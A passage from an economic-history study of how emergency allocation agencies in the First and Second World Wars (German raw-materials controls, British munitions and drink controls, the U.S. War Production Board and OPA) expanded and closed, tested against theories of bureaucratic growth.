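| Displacement effect | War raises the level of tax that voters tolerate | Postwar spending stays high; little said about mandates | Spending soon returns to its old path |
| Ratchet effect | Crisis changes laws, precedents and attitudes | Powers outlast the crisis, or return faster in the next one | Powers lapse, and the next similar crisis meets as much resistance |
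| Layering and conversion | Old laws are easier to add to or reinterpret than to replace | Dated amendments under tight wording; new uses under loose wording | Growth comes through separate new laws, or loose wording goes unused |

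## Cases from the First World War

The First World War is a good first test of these theories because the governments that fought it had little experience of allocating goods and had to invent their agencies as they went. As Chancerel (2015) describes in *Raw Materials*, all of them needed more raw materials for arms production while supplies shrank, so they restricted civilian use and managed distribution. But their agencies differed a good deal in how far they expanded and how quickly they closed.

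The table gives the common record for four cases. The British and American cases each involve two bodies.

| Body | Original mandate | Widest reach | Authority for growth | Main mechanism | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Raw Materials Department (Germany) | Scarce materials needed for defense, fewer than a dozen (August 1914) | About a hundred materials; price ceilings; stocks from occupied countries | War Ministry decisions, siege law; Federal Council for prices | Blockade, substitution, complaints about prices | Wartime task ended November 1918; its head moved to demobilization |
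| Ministry of Munitions (Britain) | Supply of munitions (June 1915) | Labour, profits, metals, state factories | Acts of Parliament | Shells needed workers and materials | Closed 1921 |
| Central Control Board (Britain) | Drink in areas important to the war (1915) | Pub hours for most of the population; ownership of pubs in three districts | Defence regulations | Fear of lost output | Abolished 1921; Carlisle pubs sold in the 1970s |
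| War Industries Board (United States) | Coordinate war orders (July 1917) | Priorities, many prices, product styles | Presidential letter and order (1918) | Competing military orders | Closed 1 January 1919 |
| Fuel Administration (United States) | Price and distribution of coal (August 1917) | Closure of factories (January 1918) | Existing statute | Coal and railway shortages | Closed 1919; controls briefly revived that autumn |
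| Allied Maritime Transport Council | Coordinate Allied shipping (December 1917) | Practically every import of three countries | Agreements between ministers | Every import needed a ship | Dissolved April 1919; its Executive in February 1920 |

### Germany's War Raw Materials Department

On 8 August 1914, four days after Britain declared war, the industrialist Walther Rathenau warned the Prussian War Ministry that Germany had only a few months' supply of essential materials. The next day, the minister decided to create an organization to deal with the problem and put Rathenau in charge. In his lecture *The organization of raw materials supply*, Rathenau (1915) recalled starting with five people in four small rooms.

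Nobody knew how much material Germany had, and officials told Walther Rathenau that proper statistics would take six months. He instead surveyed the Prussian War Ministry's 900 to 1,000 suppliers and assumed that the rest of the economy held about as many months' stock as they did. Within three weeks he concluded that most of the materials would run out in well under a year.

The department's mandate covered substances that served national defense and that Germany could not obtain in sufficient quantity at home over the long term. It excluded food and liquid fuels. Fewer than a dozen materials qualified at first, but the number rose from week to week, eventually to about a hundred.

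Whether this was scope creep depends on how one reads the mandate. The list of goods grew at least eightfold, but the definition stayed the same because it set a condition instead of listing particular materials. More materials met that condition as the blockade continued.

The blockade also makes spillover harder to identify here. If British ships stopped cotton and rubber in the same month, both would go on the list, though neither shortage caused the other. But the department also pushed users from one material to another. Munitions makers replaced rarer metals with zinc and steel, and cloth makers changed the mix of fibres in army uniforms. Each change raised demand for the substitute. Rathenau doesn't give dates for the additions, so we can't tell how many of the hundred materials became scarce in this way.

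The department's powers grew out of very old law. According to Rathenau, existing law let a cavalry captain demand oats from a village mayor and take them if the mayor was slow. Rathenau and his colleagues relied on the state of siege, and on what he admitted was "some arbitrariness", to create a new kind of requisition. Under it, the owner of a stock of copper kept the metal and could process or sell it, but only for war purposes. Outright confiscation would have made the state responsible for millions of separate lots of metal.

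A metal firm whose stock was under requisition could no longer do peacetime work. Rathenau's colleagues at the electrical company AEG told him that the decrees might put 60,000 of its workers out of a job. The department allowed exemptions for two months while firms converted to war orders. By then it was in effect deciding which factories could keep making civilian goods, although its mandate mentioned only materials.

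The department also moved from dividing stocks to creating them. Explosives required nitrogen compounds, and Rathenau illustrated the problem with made-up numbers in roughly the right proportions. In his example, Germany had 90 tons and expected to capture 50 more in Belgium, enough for 14 months at 10 tons a month. But the army later asked for 16 tons a month, then 21, then 27, and at that last rate the supply would last only about five months. The department had already arranged for chemical firms to build new plants, because it feared that the war in the east would grow. The forecast of shortage came before the new task, as the theory of spreading shortages would predict, though the shortage was caused by the army's guns rather than by the controls.

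Price control is harder to classify, because politicians may have given the department a job outside its main task, or the department may have found the job by itself. Members of the Reichstag, the German parliament, complained in November 1914 about the cost of materials. The department drew up price ceilings for metals, then had to cover alloys, scrap and half-finished products, and the ceilings for wool ran to hundreds of entries. Rathenau says the work had begun before the complaints, and he describes it as close to an excursion into general economic policy.

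### The war companies

Semi-private war companies did most of the daily work. The army and navy insisted on choosing their own manufacturers, so somebody had to make sure that materials reached the firms with contracts. The department founded a company for metals and another for chemicals, then similar bodies for jute, wool, rubber, cotton, leather, hides, flax, linen and horsehair, although some of these were only accounting offices. The companies collected and stored the material and supplied it at fixed prices to firms with war orders.

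Industry ran these companies but could not take dividends from them. Government commissioners had a veto, and a separate commission, led by officials or members of chambers of commerce, handled valuation and distribution. By the end of 1915 the department itself had nearly 500 officials, but most of the agency's workforce, several thousand people, was employed by the companies and their branches.

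The arrangement matches the bureau-shaping model, but Rathenau's own explanation is also plausible. He said that no government office could have handled so many shipments and payments.

The companies gave firms a say in a system that supplied them, which might turn those firms into organized beneficiaries. But the firms did not create the system. Metal producers asked what the point was of a company that earned nothing, and one prominent chemical manufacturer travelled around the Rhineland warning others against the idea. The evidence here is a lecture from 1915, which is too early to show whether industry later came to value the companies.

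Rathenau left the department on 1 April 1915 but hoped it would outlive the war and become the core of an "economic general staff" that would maintain stockpiles and plan for the next mobilization. This is close to what Niskanen would expect from the founder of a bureau. The department did not take that form. Germany lost the war, and in November 1918 the new government put Rathenau's successor, Joseph Koeth, in charge of demobilization instead.

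### Munitions, labour and drink in Britain

The British army ran short of shells in the spring of 1915, and in June the government created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George to produce more of them. Making shells required skilled workers as well as steel. If two factories raise wages to compete for the same 100 fitters, the country still has only 100 fitters and makes no more shells.

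The Munitions of War Act, which Parliament passed in July 1915, restricted strikes and limited profits in the factories it controlled. It also made it difficult for munitions workers to change jobs without their employer's consent, because a worker who left without a certificate could not take other munitions work for six weeks. By the armistice the Ministry of Munitions had a staff of about 65,000.

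Labour was an input to shells, so the case fits the theory of spreading shortages well. It fits Wilson's theory of autonomy less well, since labour control was unfamiliar and contentious work, yet Lloyd George sought it. However, Parliament granted these powers within weeks of the ministry's founding, so one could reasonably count them as part of the original mandate. The job restrictions also shrank before the emergency ended, when the government abolished leaving certificates in 1917 after protests from workers.

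Ministers also blamed drink for lost working hours. In March 1915 Lloyd George had told shipbuilding employers that drink was a deadlier enemy than Germany or Austria. The government set up a separate Central Control Board (Liquor Traffic) to regulate alcohol in areas important to the war, beginning with ports and munitions districts. The Board cut opening hours sharply, banned customers from buying drinks for one another, and extended its areas until they covered most of the population. It may have extended them because drinkers were crossing into unregulated districts, or because of worries about output in one town after another.

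In 1916 the Board went further around Carlisle, near the Scottish border, where a huge explosives factory at Gretna had brought in thousands of workers. It bought the local breweries and nearly all the pubs, closed many of them, and put salaried managers in charge of the rest so that nobody on the premises gained by selling more drink. It set up smaller schemes at Enfield, north of London, and on the Cromarty Firth in Scotland.

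Parliament abolished the Board in 1921, but the Home Office inherited the Carlisle pubs and ran them for another fifty years, long after their connection to shell production had ended. An Act of 1971 ended state management, and the government sold the pubs over the next few years.

State ownership helps explain why this part of the scheme lasted, because the pubs remained public until the government sold them, while emergency orders lapsed with their legal authority. The Carlisle pubs also made money, so the Treasury had little reason to force a sale, and supporters of temperance could defend them as an alternative to private brewers. Ownership did not guarantee survival, since the government sold the Enfield pubs in the 1920s.

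Carlisle is a fairly clear but small and odd example of the ratchet effect. Afternoon closing affected far more people. Parliament kept a version of it in the peacetime licensing law of 1921, and pubs in England and Wales generally could not stay open through a weekday afternoon until 1988, 67 years after the agency that introduced the rule had ended.

### The American boards

The United States created the War Industries Board in July 1917 to coordinate war orders, and at first it could do little more than advise. President Wilson strengthened it in March 1918, when he made the financier Bernard Baruch its chairman, and in May he separated it from the advisory council that had founded it. The Board ranked orders, helped set prices and persuaded manufacturers to make fewer styles of their products. It never gained control of military purchasing. A firm that ignored its rankings risked losing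 coal or railway cars, but other agencies controlled those.

The Fuel Administration had a firmer basis in law, because Congress had authorized the President in August 1917 to control the price and distribution of coal. He fixed prices that month, so price played a smaller part in determining who went without. The following winter, snow and congested railways held up coal deliveries, and loaded ships sat in Atlantic ports waiting for fuel. On 17 January 1918 the fuel administrator, Harry Garfield, ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to shut for five days, and then on a series of Mondays.

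An agency founded to distribute coal was now deciding when much of American industry could work. It needed no new mandate, because factories burned coal and the agency could stop them by withholding it. Its practical power had grown greatly, but only briefly, as Garfield dropped the Monday closures in February.

The War Industries Board had been growing for more than a year when the armistice was signed on 11 November 1918, but it began lifting its controls within days. Its chairman, Bernard Baruch, was well connected, yet he recommended closing it. Wilson agreed, and the Board ceased to exist on 1 January 1919, about seven weeks after the fighting stopped. It is a counterexample to the claim that emergency agencies always expand and then resist closure.

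The Board's weak formal powers probably made it easier to close. It depended on a presidential order and on the cooperation of firms and other agencies, so Congress didn't have to repeal anything. Inertia therefore favoured closure, whereas it worked against closure in the case of the Carlisle pubs.

Some people wanted to keep part of the system. Early in 1919 George Peek, who had worked at the Board, led a new Industrial Board in the Commerce Department that tried to agree on stable prices with steel producers. The government's Railroad Administration, a very large buyer of steel, refused to accept the prices, and the Industrial Board collapsed within months. The Railroad Administration, which stood to lose most from the prices, was a single customer with great bargaining power, unlike the scattered consumers in Olson's theory.

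The Roosevelt administration nevertheless revived the wartime model in 1933, when it set up the National Recovery Administration to organize industry during the Depression. It chose Hugh Johnson, formerly the army's representative on the War Industries Board, to run the new agency. This looks like one of the legacies that Higgs describes, but the agency had a different purpose from the board's, and the Supreme Court struck down its main powers in 1935.

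### How allocating ships meant judging imports

The Allied Maritime Transport Council brought together ministers from Britain, France and Italy and a delegate from the United States. Arthur Salter, who directed ship requisitioning at Britain's Ministry of Shipping, chaired its Executive, the small group of officials who did the daily work. *Allied Shipping Control* (Salter, 1921) explains how officials whose job was to find suitable ships ended up weighing one country's need for sugar against another's.

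Before the war, freight rates determined what the world's roughly 8,000 ocean-going ships carried, so no official had to decide whether wheat mattered more than cotton. Salter gives the example of a fleet that can carry 300 million tons when merchants want to ship 400 million. Freight rates rise, owners bring old vessels back into service, and merchants buy from nearer countries. Together these changes might add 20 million tons of capacity. The remaining 80 million tons go unshipped because their owners won't pay the higher rate.

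When war broke out, the British government requisitioned the ships it needed for the army and navy and paid fixed rates for them. Everyone else competed for the remaining ships, and freight rates soared. After a time, brewers could outbid bread makers, so ships brought in barley for beer and left wheat behind.

The government then tried banning or licensing less important imports, which would have left shipping officials out of the decision. But most goods had substitutes. If the government banned foreign furniture, British furniture makers used more timber, which the country then had to replace with imports. Brewers who lost their foreign barley bought the home-grown barley that would have fed pigs. In 1916 the committee overseeing shipping asked for imports to be cut at a rate of 13 million tons a year. Officials thought they could ban at most 4 million, and the actual reduction was less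 than 2 million.

From November 1915, another committee forced the owners of certain ships to carry grain. The freight rate for wheat fell, but each ship the committee moved into the grain trade left one fewer for other goods, and nobody had compared the grain with the goods it displaced.

The government was also starting to buy the country's whole supply of some important commodities, for reasons that Salter says had nothing to do with shipping. It asked its own shipping department to carry them because requisitioned ships were much cheaper than private ones. Since a single buyer now wanted the wheat, the sugar and the timber, prices could not show which it needed most. Whoever assigned the ships had to decide, unless somebody else did.

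German submarines then made the choice much harder. Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917. Chancerel, who had no part in these events, also concludes that the submarines made transport the largest economic concern of the war. Ships were fairly interchangeable, so cutting oat imports could free space for nitrates, perhaps after several swaps between vessels. That gave shipping officials a reason to question every import, including those carried in quite different ships.

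The same reasoning applied between allies. Early in 1918 Britain agreed to supply whatever ships France and Italy lacked for their agreed shares of wheat. If France moved ten of its own ships from wheat to commercial cargoes, Britain would have to send ten more to carry French wheat, in effect providing the ships for the commercial cargoes. The British ministry therefore made its help conditional on being satisfied with how an ally used its ships and arranged its supplies.

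By April the Council faced a gap of 8.5 million tons between the imports governments wanted and what their ships could carry. It decided to extend a system of Allied committees to review each commodity. There were eventually twenty committees, covering goods that included tobacco, paper, wool, explosives and steel.

In the autumn of 1918 the Executive calculated that Britain, France and Italy could import 72.5 million tons over the coming year. It set aside 25.2 million for coal and 7.5 million for raw materials outside the munitions program. That left 39.8 million for food and munitions, whose planners had asked for 49 million. The Executive recommended cutting food from 27 million to 22 million and munitions from 22 million to 17.8 million, and the Council fixed totals for both in October. Departments could judge their requests by a simple measure, since every 5,000 tons of imports they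 gave up allowed another 1,000 American soldiers to go to France.

The Council's powers remained mostly advisory even as the range of goods under review became enormous. It directly controlled only about 500,000 tons of chartered neutral shipping. Delegates had considered giving an international board full authority over a common fleet but rejected the idea, partly because a country might be outvoted on the use of its own ships.

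This case fits the theory of spreading shortages, but it differs in an important way from Mises's account of milk and fodder. Control of ships removed the price mechanism that had determined whether they carried wheat or other cargoes, so the allocator had to choose, but it didn't make wheat scarce. An agency controlling something that few industries used, such as horsehair, would not have had the same problem.

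Salter insists that the shipping officials did not want the responsibility. They supported the commodity committees because these would return most of the choices to people who understood food or munitions. If so, they resembled Wilson's reluctant agencies during the war.

Around the time of the armistice, however, the Executive proposed converting the Council into a General Economic Council that would deal with reconstruction, food and other scarce goods. Britain put the plan to its allies on 13 November 1918. The American government rejected it, preferring to close wartime bodies and create new ones where necessary. Later events partly support Salter's argument that the Allies needed such a council. In February 1919, after losing three months, they founded a Supreme Economic Council with much the same people and functions. But theories of bureaucratic ambition also predict that officials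 will call their organization indispensable just as its task is ending.

The Council dissolved in April 1919, and its Executive, which by then was mostly managing German ships, followed in February 1920. By March 1919 shipping was about as tight as in the worst period of the war, and over the year congested ports and slow loading cut what ships could carry by more than 30%. The Allies still did not restore the wartime system. The shipping shortage had made control seem necessary, but governments had accepted it only to win the war.

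### Histories by the people in charge

Rathenau and Salter both ran the organizations they described, and both said those organizations grew because they had to. An ambitious official would have said the same, so their accounts are more useful for establishing the order of events than for establishing motives.

Salter warned readers to discount the bias that comes from working in a single part of an administration. As a former official, he also left out all names and any personal praise or blame, which makes it hard to tell who asked for a new power and who resisted it. He did reprint official papers and shipping statistics, so readers can at least check whether a shortage came before a particular step.

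Rathenau's account is harder to check because he was speaking in the middle of the war and disguised his nitrogen figures. It spread quickly. *Rathenau and the Organization of the Wartime Economy* (The Arizona Republican, 1916) was one of many American newspaper articles about his work published within weeks of the lecture. In the lecture, he claimed that the British blockade of raw materials had become ineffective. Salter thought that the blockade as a whole almost defeated Germany a year later. Both claims can be true if food was the main problem, but Rathenau could not have known how the system would perform over three more years of war.

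Most descriptions of the people who went without come from the officials who refused them. A brewer might have called the barley ban useless, and a metal manufacturer might have said that his competitors had friends in the war company. Rathenau doesn't explain how his department handled claims from AEG, although he and his deputy both came from there.

Neither man could observe what would have happened without his agency. Salter was struck that Britain had kept its civilians supplied after moving between half and two-thirds of its productive capacity into war service, and he gave state control some of the credit. He also recognized that women had taken up new work and the country had stopped many kinds of construction. He wanted economists with no stake in the argument to work out how much each factor had contributed.

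## The War Production Board and price control in the United States, 1940–1947

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, Bernard Baruch, the former chairman of the War Industries Board, wanted the government to copy that board on a larger scale. He argued for freezing prices and for a single agency, under one powerful executive, to decide who got what. President Franklin Roosevelt put this off for as long as he could. But by 1943 a War Production Board directed the country's industrial materials and an Office of Price Administration controlled most consumer prices. Both agencies had closed by the middle of 1947.

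Officials left much fuller records than they had in the First World War, including monthly production figures, so historians can check some of the claims the allocators made about their own work.

| Entry | War Production Board | Office of Price Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Original mandate | General direction of war procurement and production (January 1942) | Prices, with few sanctions (April 1941); ceilings and defense-area rents by law (January 1942) |
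| Widest reach | Metals, components, tires, lumber, pulp, textiles; bans on civilian goods | Most retail prices; rationing of fuel, food and shoes; rents |
| Authority for growth | Executive orders, the Second War Powers Act, the Board's own orders | Acts of Congress, executive orders, rationing power delegated by the Board |
| Main mechanism | Military orders beyond capacity; shortages of related goods | General inflation; substitution between goods |
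| Ending | Replaced November 1945; successor merged December 1946 and closed 1947 | Powers lapsed and returned in July 1946; merged December 1946; rent control survived |

### Four agencies in twenty months

In August 1939 Roosevelt asked a board of businessmen to plan for mobilization, and they recommended an all-powerful agency along the lines Baruch favored. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) describes how Roosevelt thanked them, filed their report and dissolved the board that November.

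As German armies advanced through France in May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense. Its members included William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. They could make plans and help speed up contracts, but they couldn't give orders. They still hired staffs, which became the core of the later agencies.

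The Office of Production Management took over the Commission's industrial work in January 1941. Knudsen and Hillman ran it together because Roosevelt saw no need for a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat". The office's main tool was the priority rating, but the military's Munitions Board was issuing ratings too. In August 1941, Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to set one policy for all the ratings, with Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, as its director. Knudsen and Nelson were now each other's superiors, because Knudsen sat on the new board and Nelson passed its decisions to Knudsen's office.

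After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt abandoned shared command. In January 1942 he created the War Production Board under Nelson alone and told it to "exercise general direction over the war procurement and production program". In March Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the President allocate any material or facilities whenever defense needs would cause a shortage. He delegated this power to the Board.

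Like the mandate of Germany's War Raw Materials Department, the Act set a condition for allocation but did not limit which goods could be allocated. The Board could start allocating lumber or photographic film without new approval from Congress, so most of its later expansion stayed within its legal mandate.

### How the top rating filled up

The rating system began with the letters A, B and C, each divided into ten numbered grades, with A-1 the highest. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one was late. Contractors could also rate their own orders to subcontractors, and they had the same reason to choose A-1.

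Suppose a mill can supply 100 tons a month and A-1 orders total 130. Because these orders all have the same rating, the mill fills them by date, and 30 tons of orders wait however urgent they are. The allocator then creates a higher grade for the most urgent 50 tons. The mill fills those first, which leaves 50 tons for the other 80 tons of A-1 orders. It can fill only about 63% of them, compared with 77% before. Every officer whose order is still A-1 now has a stronger reason to ask for the new grade. Once officers have moved another 60 tons into it, orders in that grade total 110 tons, more than the mill can supply, and the allocator needs a third grade.

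Priority inflation happened quickly. In November 1941 officials split the A-1 rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ones, up to AAA.

Ranking orders by priority could not bring their total within what the country could produce. In February 1942 the Board's Planning Committee thought the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and construction that year, but $47 billion was scheduled, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). Nelson had decided to try for the higher figure. The official history of the war economy, the Bureau of the Budget's *The United States at War* (1946), puts the gap at $20 billion, based on a count in January. Some officers ordered goods two years before anyone could ship them. *Full Tide of War*, the part of the Bureau's history on production,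 records that shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while builders of escort vessels needed it at once.

Under pressure from the Board, and only after a fight, the Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered. The Board, which had started by ranking orders, was now questioning how many tanks the Army needed and when.

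### Dividing metal by the ton

The Board's first replacement for ratings was the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory in 1942 for some 10,000 large war contractors. Each plant reported its orders, its stocks and the materials it needed, and the Board told it how much of each material it could buy. This stopped contractors from rating their own purchases of raw materials and exposed large hidden stocks. But officials in Washington had to set quantities plant by plant for a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and they didn't have the staff to do it. The Army and several large industrialists called the plan unworkable.

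Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Munitions Board, joined the War Production Board in September 1942. The Army wanted a fixed percentage of each material for every claimant, car engineers had their own scheme, and the Board's steel committee had just returned from England recommending the British scheme. Eberstadt brought these groups together behind locked doors, with British advisers, and announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November.

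The Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum, on the theory that whoever controlled these metals could steer the rest of industry. The Board set only each claimant agency's share, which the agency and its contractors then divided.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff stress that this was a retreat. The new plan covered fewer materials than the old one and moved most decisions out of the Board. The reason was probably workload rather than the dislike of routine that the bureau-shaping model assumes, because the Board had tried to handle the details itself under the earlier plan and couldn't.

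### One quarter's steel

The figures for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff, show how an allotment worked.

| Stage | Million short tons |
|---|---|
| Claimants' stated needs | 19.599 |
| Estimated supply | 15.376 |
| The Board's allotments to claimants | 16.699 |
| Claimants' allotments to main contractors | 15.890 |

The claimants together asked for 27% more steel than the mills could make. They expected a cut, so they had a reason to ask for too much. The Board's Requirements Committee cut the total by about 15% but still promised 1.3 million tons more than the expected supply.

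The War Production Board deliberately allotted more steel than was available because some allotments never turned into orders. A claimant might find that a factory had no workers to use its steel, or might change a program halfway through the quarter. The claimants passed on only 95% of what they received, which was still half a million tons too much, but more of it went unused further down the chain.

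According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), military agencies received an average of about 55% of the carbon steel in 1944 and foreign claimants another 10%, counting what reached them through the Board's own industry divisions. At those rates, the 16.7 million tons would have divided into 9.2 million for the military, 1.7 million for export and 5.8 million for everything else, including railways, farms, power stations and factory repairs. The Office of Civilian Requirements, which applied for steel for household goods, received less than 1.5%, equivalent to under 250,000 of the 16.7 million tons.

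Suppose the Navy gives a shipyard 10,000 tons from its share. The yard needs 9,600 tons for hulls and passes 400 to a pump maker, who orders from a mill using the Navy's allotment number, which serves as a ration ticket. If the pump maker uses only 380 tons, the other 20 are still deducted from the Navy's account, but no one has set them aside for another use. Makers of bolts or motors had hundreds of customers and could not collect allotment numbers from each one, so they applied directly to the Board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

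Even this simpler system produced a lot of paperwork. In late 1943, 15% of the applications accounted for 90% of the steel requested, so the Board cut applications from 210,000 to 120,000 a year and moved more than half of the remaining applications to its field offices.

### Valves, tires and work clothes

The Board also issued limitation orders, which restricted or banned civilian products, so that steel needed for tanks would not go into cars. Car makers stopped building passenger cars in February 1942. Other orders simplified products, and one limited the cloth in women's dresses.

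By the end of 1942, many programs were short of components rather than metal. A shipyard could have all its steel and still lack valves or motors. Manufacturers still filled component orders under the old priority ratings, and those with too many top-rated orders filled them by date. So the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited.

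In February 1943 the Board issued General Scheduling Order M-293, which sorted scarce components into three classes. Makers of the least critical components sent in reports. Makers of those in the middle class could ship only on schedules the Board had approved. For the most critical components, a buyer needed the Board's permission even to place an order, and the Board could choose the factory. In June the Board added a voluntary scheme that traced each part to the ship or tank it was for, and in September it made the scheme compulsory. In February 1944 it dropped the class of components it had created for the scheme, because there was too much paperwork.

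The Board extended its control from steel to valves because the two were useful only together. The military programs had caused the shortage of valves, not the control of steel. Mises described a different path to wider control, in which a control itself drives producers away.

The handling of textiles in 1944 is closer to his account. The Army needed so much cotton duck, a heavy canvas, that officials had every suitable loom converted to make it. Those looms normally made cloth for work clothes, which then ran short. That summer the Board introduced another plan to steer the remaining cotton fabric into cheap and medium-priced clothing.

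The War Production Board also allocated wood pulp from 1943, and tires and lumber from the third quarter of 1944. Tires show how the rules for orders with equal ratings could push an agency toward allocation. The Army could predict from actuarial tables how many replacement tires it would need, so it ordered early. A truck maker couldn't know the size of his next Army contract, so he ordered later and had to wait behind the earlier orders, although the Army needed the trucks just as badly.

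The Board wrote that solving the metals problem had freed it to pay more attention to other goods. It named a shortage behind each new plan, and it reported cutting its staff, its spending and its list of scheduled components in the same year. Both points count against the view, which a follower of Niskanen might take, that the agency was looking for work. All of this comes from the Board's own report, so it calls for some skepticism, though the Board is unlikely to have invented a staff cut.

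### Jobs the Board gave away and jobs others wanted

Late in 1942 Nelson agreed to give up whatever power the Board had over manpower, and as much of its power over food as possible. He apparently thought the Board was already "too big" and that controlling materials would protect its interests well enough. His decision is hard to reconcile with the theory that officials maximise budgets. It fits Wilson's view that they prefer a task they know how to do, especially as allocating workers would have brought the Board into conflict with both unions and employers.

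The Board stayed involved in labor questions after it gave up formal power over them. In October 1942 it ordered gold mines to close, largely in the hope that the miners would go to copper mines. By 1944 labor was the scarcest resource, and local committees under the Board ranked factories by urgency to guide the War Manpower Commission in sending workers.

Roosevelt made Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, coordinator for petroleum in May 1941, with authority to collect facts and make recommendations. In August 1942 Ickes submitted a draft order that would have given him control over most oil prices, the use of tankers and the approval of rationing rules. The oil industry supported him because it disliked the prices set by the Office of Price Administration and expected better from an oil "czar".

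An ambitious official and an organized industry therefore wanted the same thing, as Niskanen and Olson would expect, but they mostly lost. More than a dozen agencies had a stake in the order, and after four months of negotiation Roosevelt signed a much weaker version that left prices with the price office and materials with the Board. The agencies that objected were protecting their own authority, and their objections stopped a rival from expanding.

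In July 1942 Congress voted to create an independent rubber agency whose needs would come before all other deliveries. Japan had cut off more than 90% of American rubber imports. Officials expected 631,000 tons of natural rubber to be available by January 1944, but essential needs were 842,000 tons even with nothing for passenger cars, so synthetic rubber had to supply the other 211,000. Roosevelt vetoed the bill because it would have given a tire factory priority over an aircraft engine factory. He placed a rubber director inside the War Production Board instead.

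The committee he appointed under Baruch to study the problem also recommended gasoline rationing for the whole country as "the only way of saving rubber". The government already controlled the sale of new tires, but this didn't stop people from wearing out the ones they had. Gasoline was short on the East Coast, where submarines were sinking tankers, but drivers in oil-producing states had to accept rationing too. As with steel and valves, control spread from one good to another that people used with it.

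### Prices, ration books and rents

The Office of Price Administration also began with very little power. The Advisory Commission's price division set standards only for basic scrap metals, and everyone ignored its consumer division's rent proposals of January 1941, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Price Administration*. A separate price agency followed in April 1941, but it relied mainly on persuasion, and firms that cooperated lost business to firms that didn't. Consumer prices rose 10% and producer prices 17% over the year to December 1941, according to an article by Higgs for the Independent Institute.

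The Bureau of the Budget's *Fighting Inflation* compares the government's two options. Baruch wanted one ceiling over all prices, wages and rents. The price office preferred to cap goods one at a time as their prices became a problem, which would let other prices rise where the country needed more supply. It also thought the public would not yet accept anything stricter. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 followed the selective approach and added power over rents in areas crowded by defense work.

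Selective control had already begun to spread. On 10 December 1941, with Japan threatening supplies from the Pacific, speculators bought up fats and oils. Buyers can easily replace one fat with another, so the price office had to cap cottonseed oil and lard along with the imports. Farm-state politicians were furious, and a senator introduced a resolution asking the price office to withdraw the order.

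Farm groups had more success with the Act itself. They measured prices against parity, the level that would give farm goods the same buying power as in a good period before the First World War. The House version prevented the government from capping a crop's price below 110% of parity and added two other minimums. Leon Henderson, the price administrator, calculated that average farm prices could rise to 116.6% of parity before he could cap them, about 12 points above their level at the time. He asked the Senate to remove the looser limits, though he had accepted the 110% figure before Pearl Harbor.

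In the spring of 1942 the agency froze most other prices at their March levels, which was close to what Baruch had wanted. In October Roosevelt set up an Office of Economic Stabilization to coordinate prices and wages. Mises would have expected this progression, and the order on fats and oils is a good small example of his mechanism. The wider freeze is only weak evidence for his theory, however, because officials also expected consumers' spending money in 1942 to exceed the value of available goods by about $17 billion. That much extra money would have raised prices across the economy even without the cap on lard.

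The War Production Board had the legal power to allocate goods but did not want to run ration books, so it passed rationing to the Office of Price Administration, which gave the job to more than 5,600 local boards. The *O.P.A. Bulletin for Schools and Colleges* (1943) lists the agency's three tasks as price control, rationing and rent control. The agency's predecessor had set standards for scrap metal. After Congress, the President and the War Production Board had each added to the agency's work, it affected almost every household.

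### How much the Controlled Materials Plan achieved

American munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices, and many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with much of the increase. The Bureau of the Budget described Eberstadt's reforms as "epochal". The Army's official history, by R. Elberton Smith, compared the launch of the Plan with D-Day. The Board wrote that by 1944 the Plan ran so smoothly that people found it hard to remember its difficult start.

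Landon-Lane and Rockoff think crediting the Plan is a mistake that comes from using annual figures. The Plan began partial operation in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By then, monthly munitions output had reached 86% of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets separately estimated real war output, adjusting for inefficiency in the new arms factories, and found that it rose by just 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

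They also tested statistically for dates when growth changed pace. For munitions as a whole, growth sped up in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Only ammunition growth sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the Plan started. They found no statistically significant effect of the Plan in a regression that allowed for unemployed workers. Most of the estimates were slightly positive but too imprecise to show whether the Plan helped a little or not at all.

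The unused allotments also suggest that metal was no longer very scarce at official prices, since people don't usually lose valuable ration tickets. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because orders fell. Aircraft officials at first kept what later writers called a double set of books, claiming more aluminum than they needed and not cutting production when they received less.

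Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that firms changed their behavior as soon as Eberstadt announced the Plan in November 1942, since the Board had little credibility at the time and a manufacturer who expected rationing had good reason to hoard. The Plan might have prevented a later collapse in output, but this is hard to test. Landon-Lane and Rockoff accept that the Plan may have made production somewhat more efficient. In merchant shipyards, output per hour of labor rose about 12% between July 1943 and the peak in production, but long production runs probably explain most of that increase.

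The paper's case against the Plan is strong, and Rockoff includes his own 1984 book among those that got the Plan wrong. The case against wartime control in general is weaker. The paper doesn't test what output would have been without the ban on new cars and the cuts to the Army's program, both of which came before the Plan. It suggests that high profits and wages drew firms and workers into munitions much as gold drew people to California in 1849. That explains why factories wanted war contracts, but not how the government chose between contracts when it had signed too many.

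The Plan's reputation may have mattered more than its results. When the government revived materials controls in 1950, it introduced another Controlled Materials Plan. Higgs's ratchet can therefore work through beliefs about the last emergency, even mistaken ones.

### Generals, Congress and the courts

The Board's legal powers were very broad, but it never controlled military purchasing. Within months of taking office, Nelson agreed that the Army and Navy could place orders without his approval. He may have had little choice, because the Board had no staff who could examine so many contracts. After the services signed a contract, the Board had to find the steel for it.

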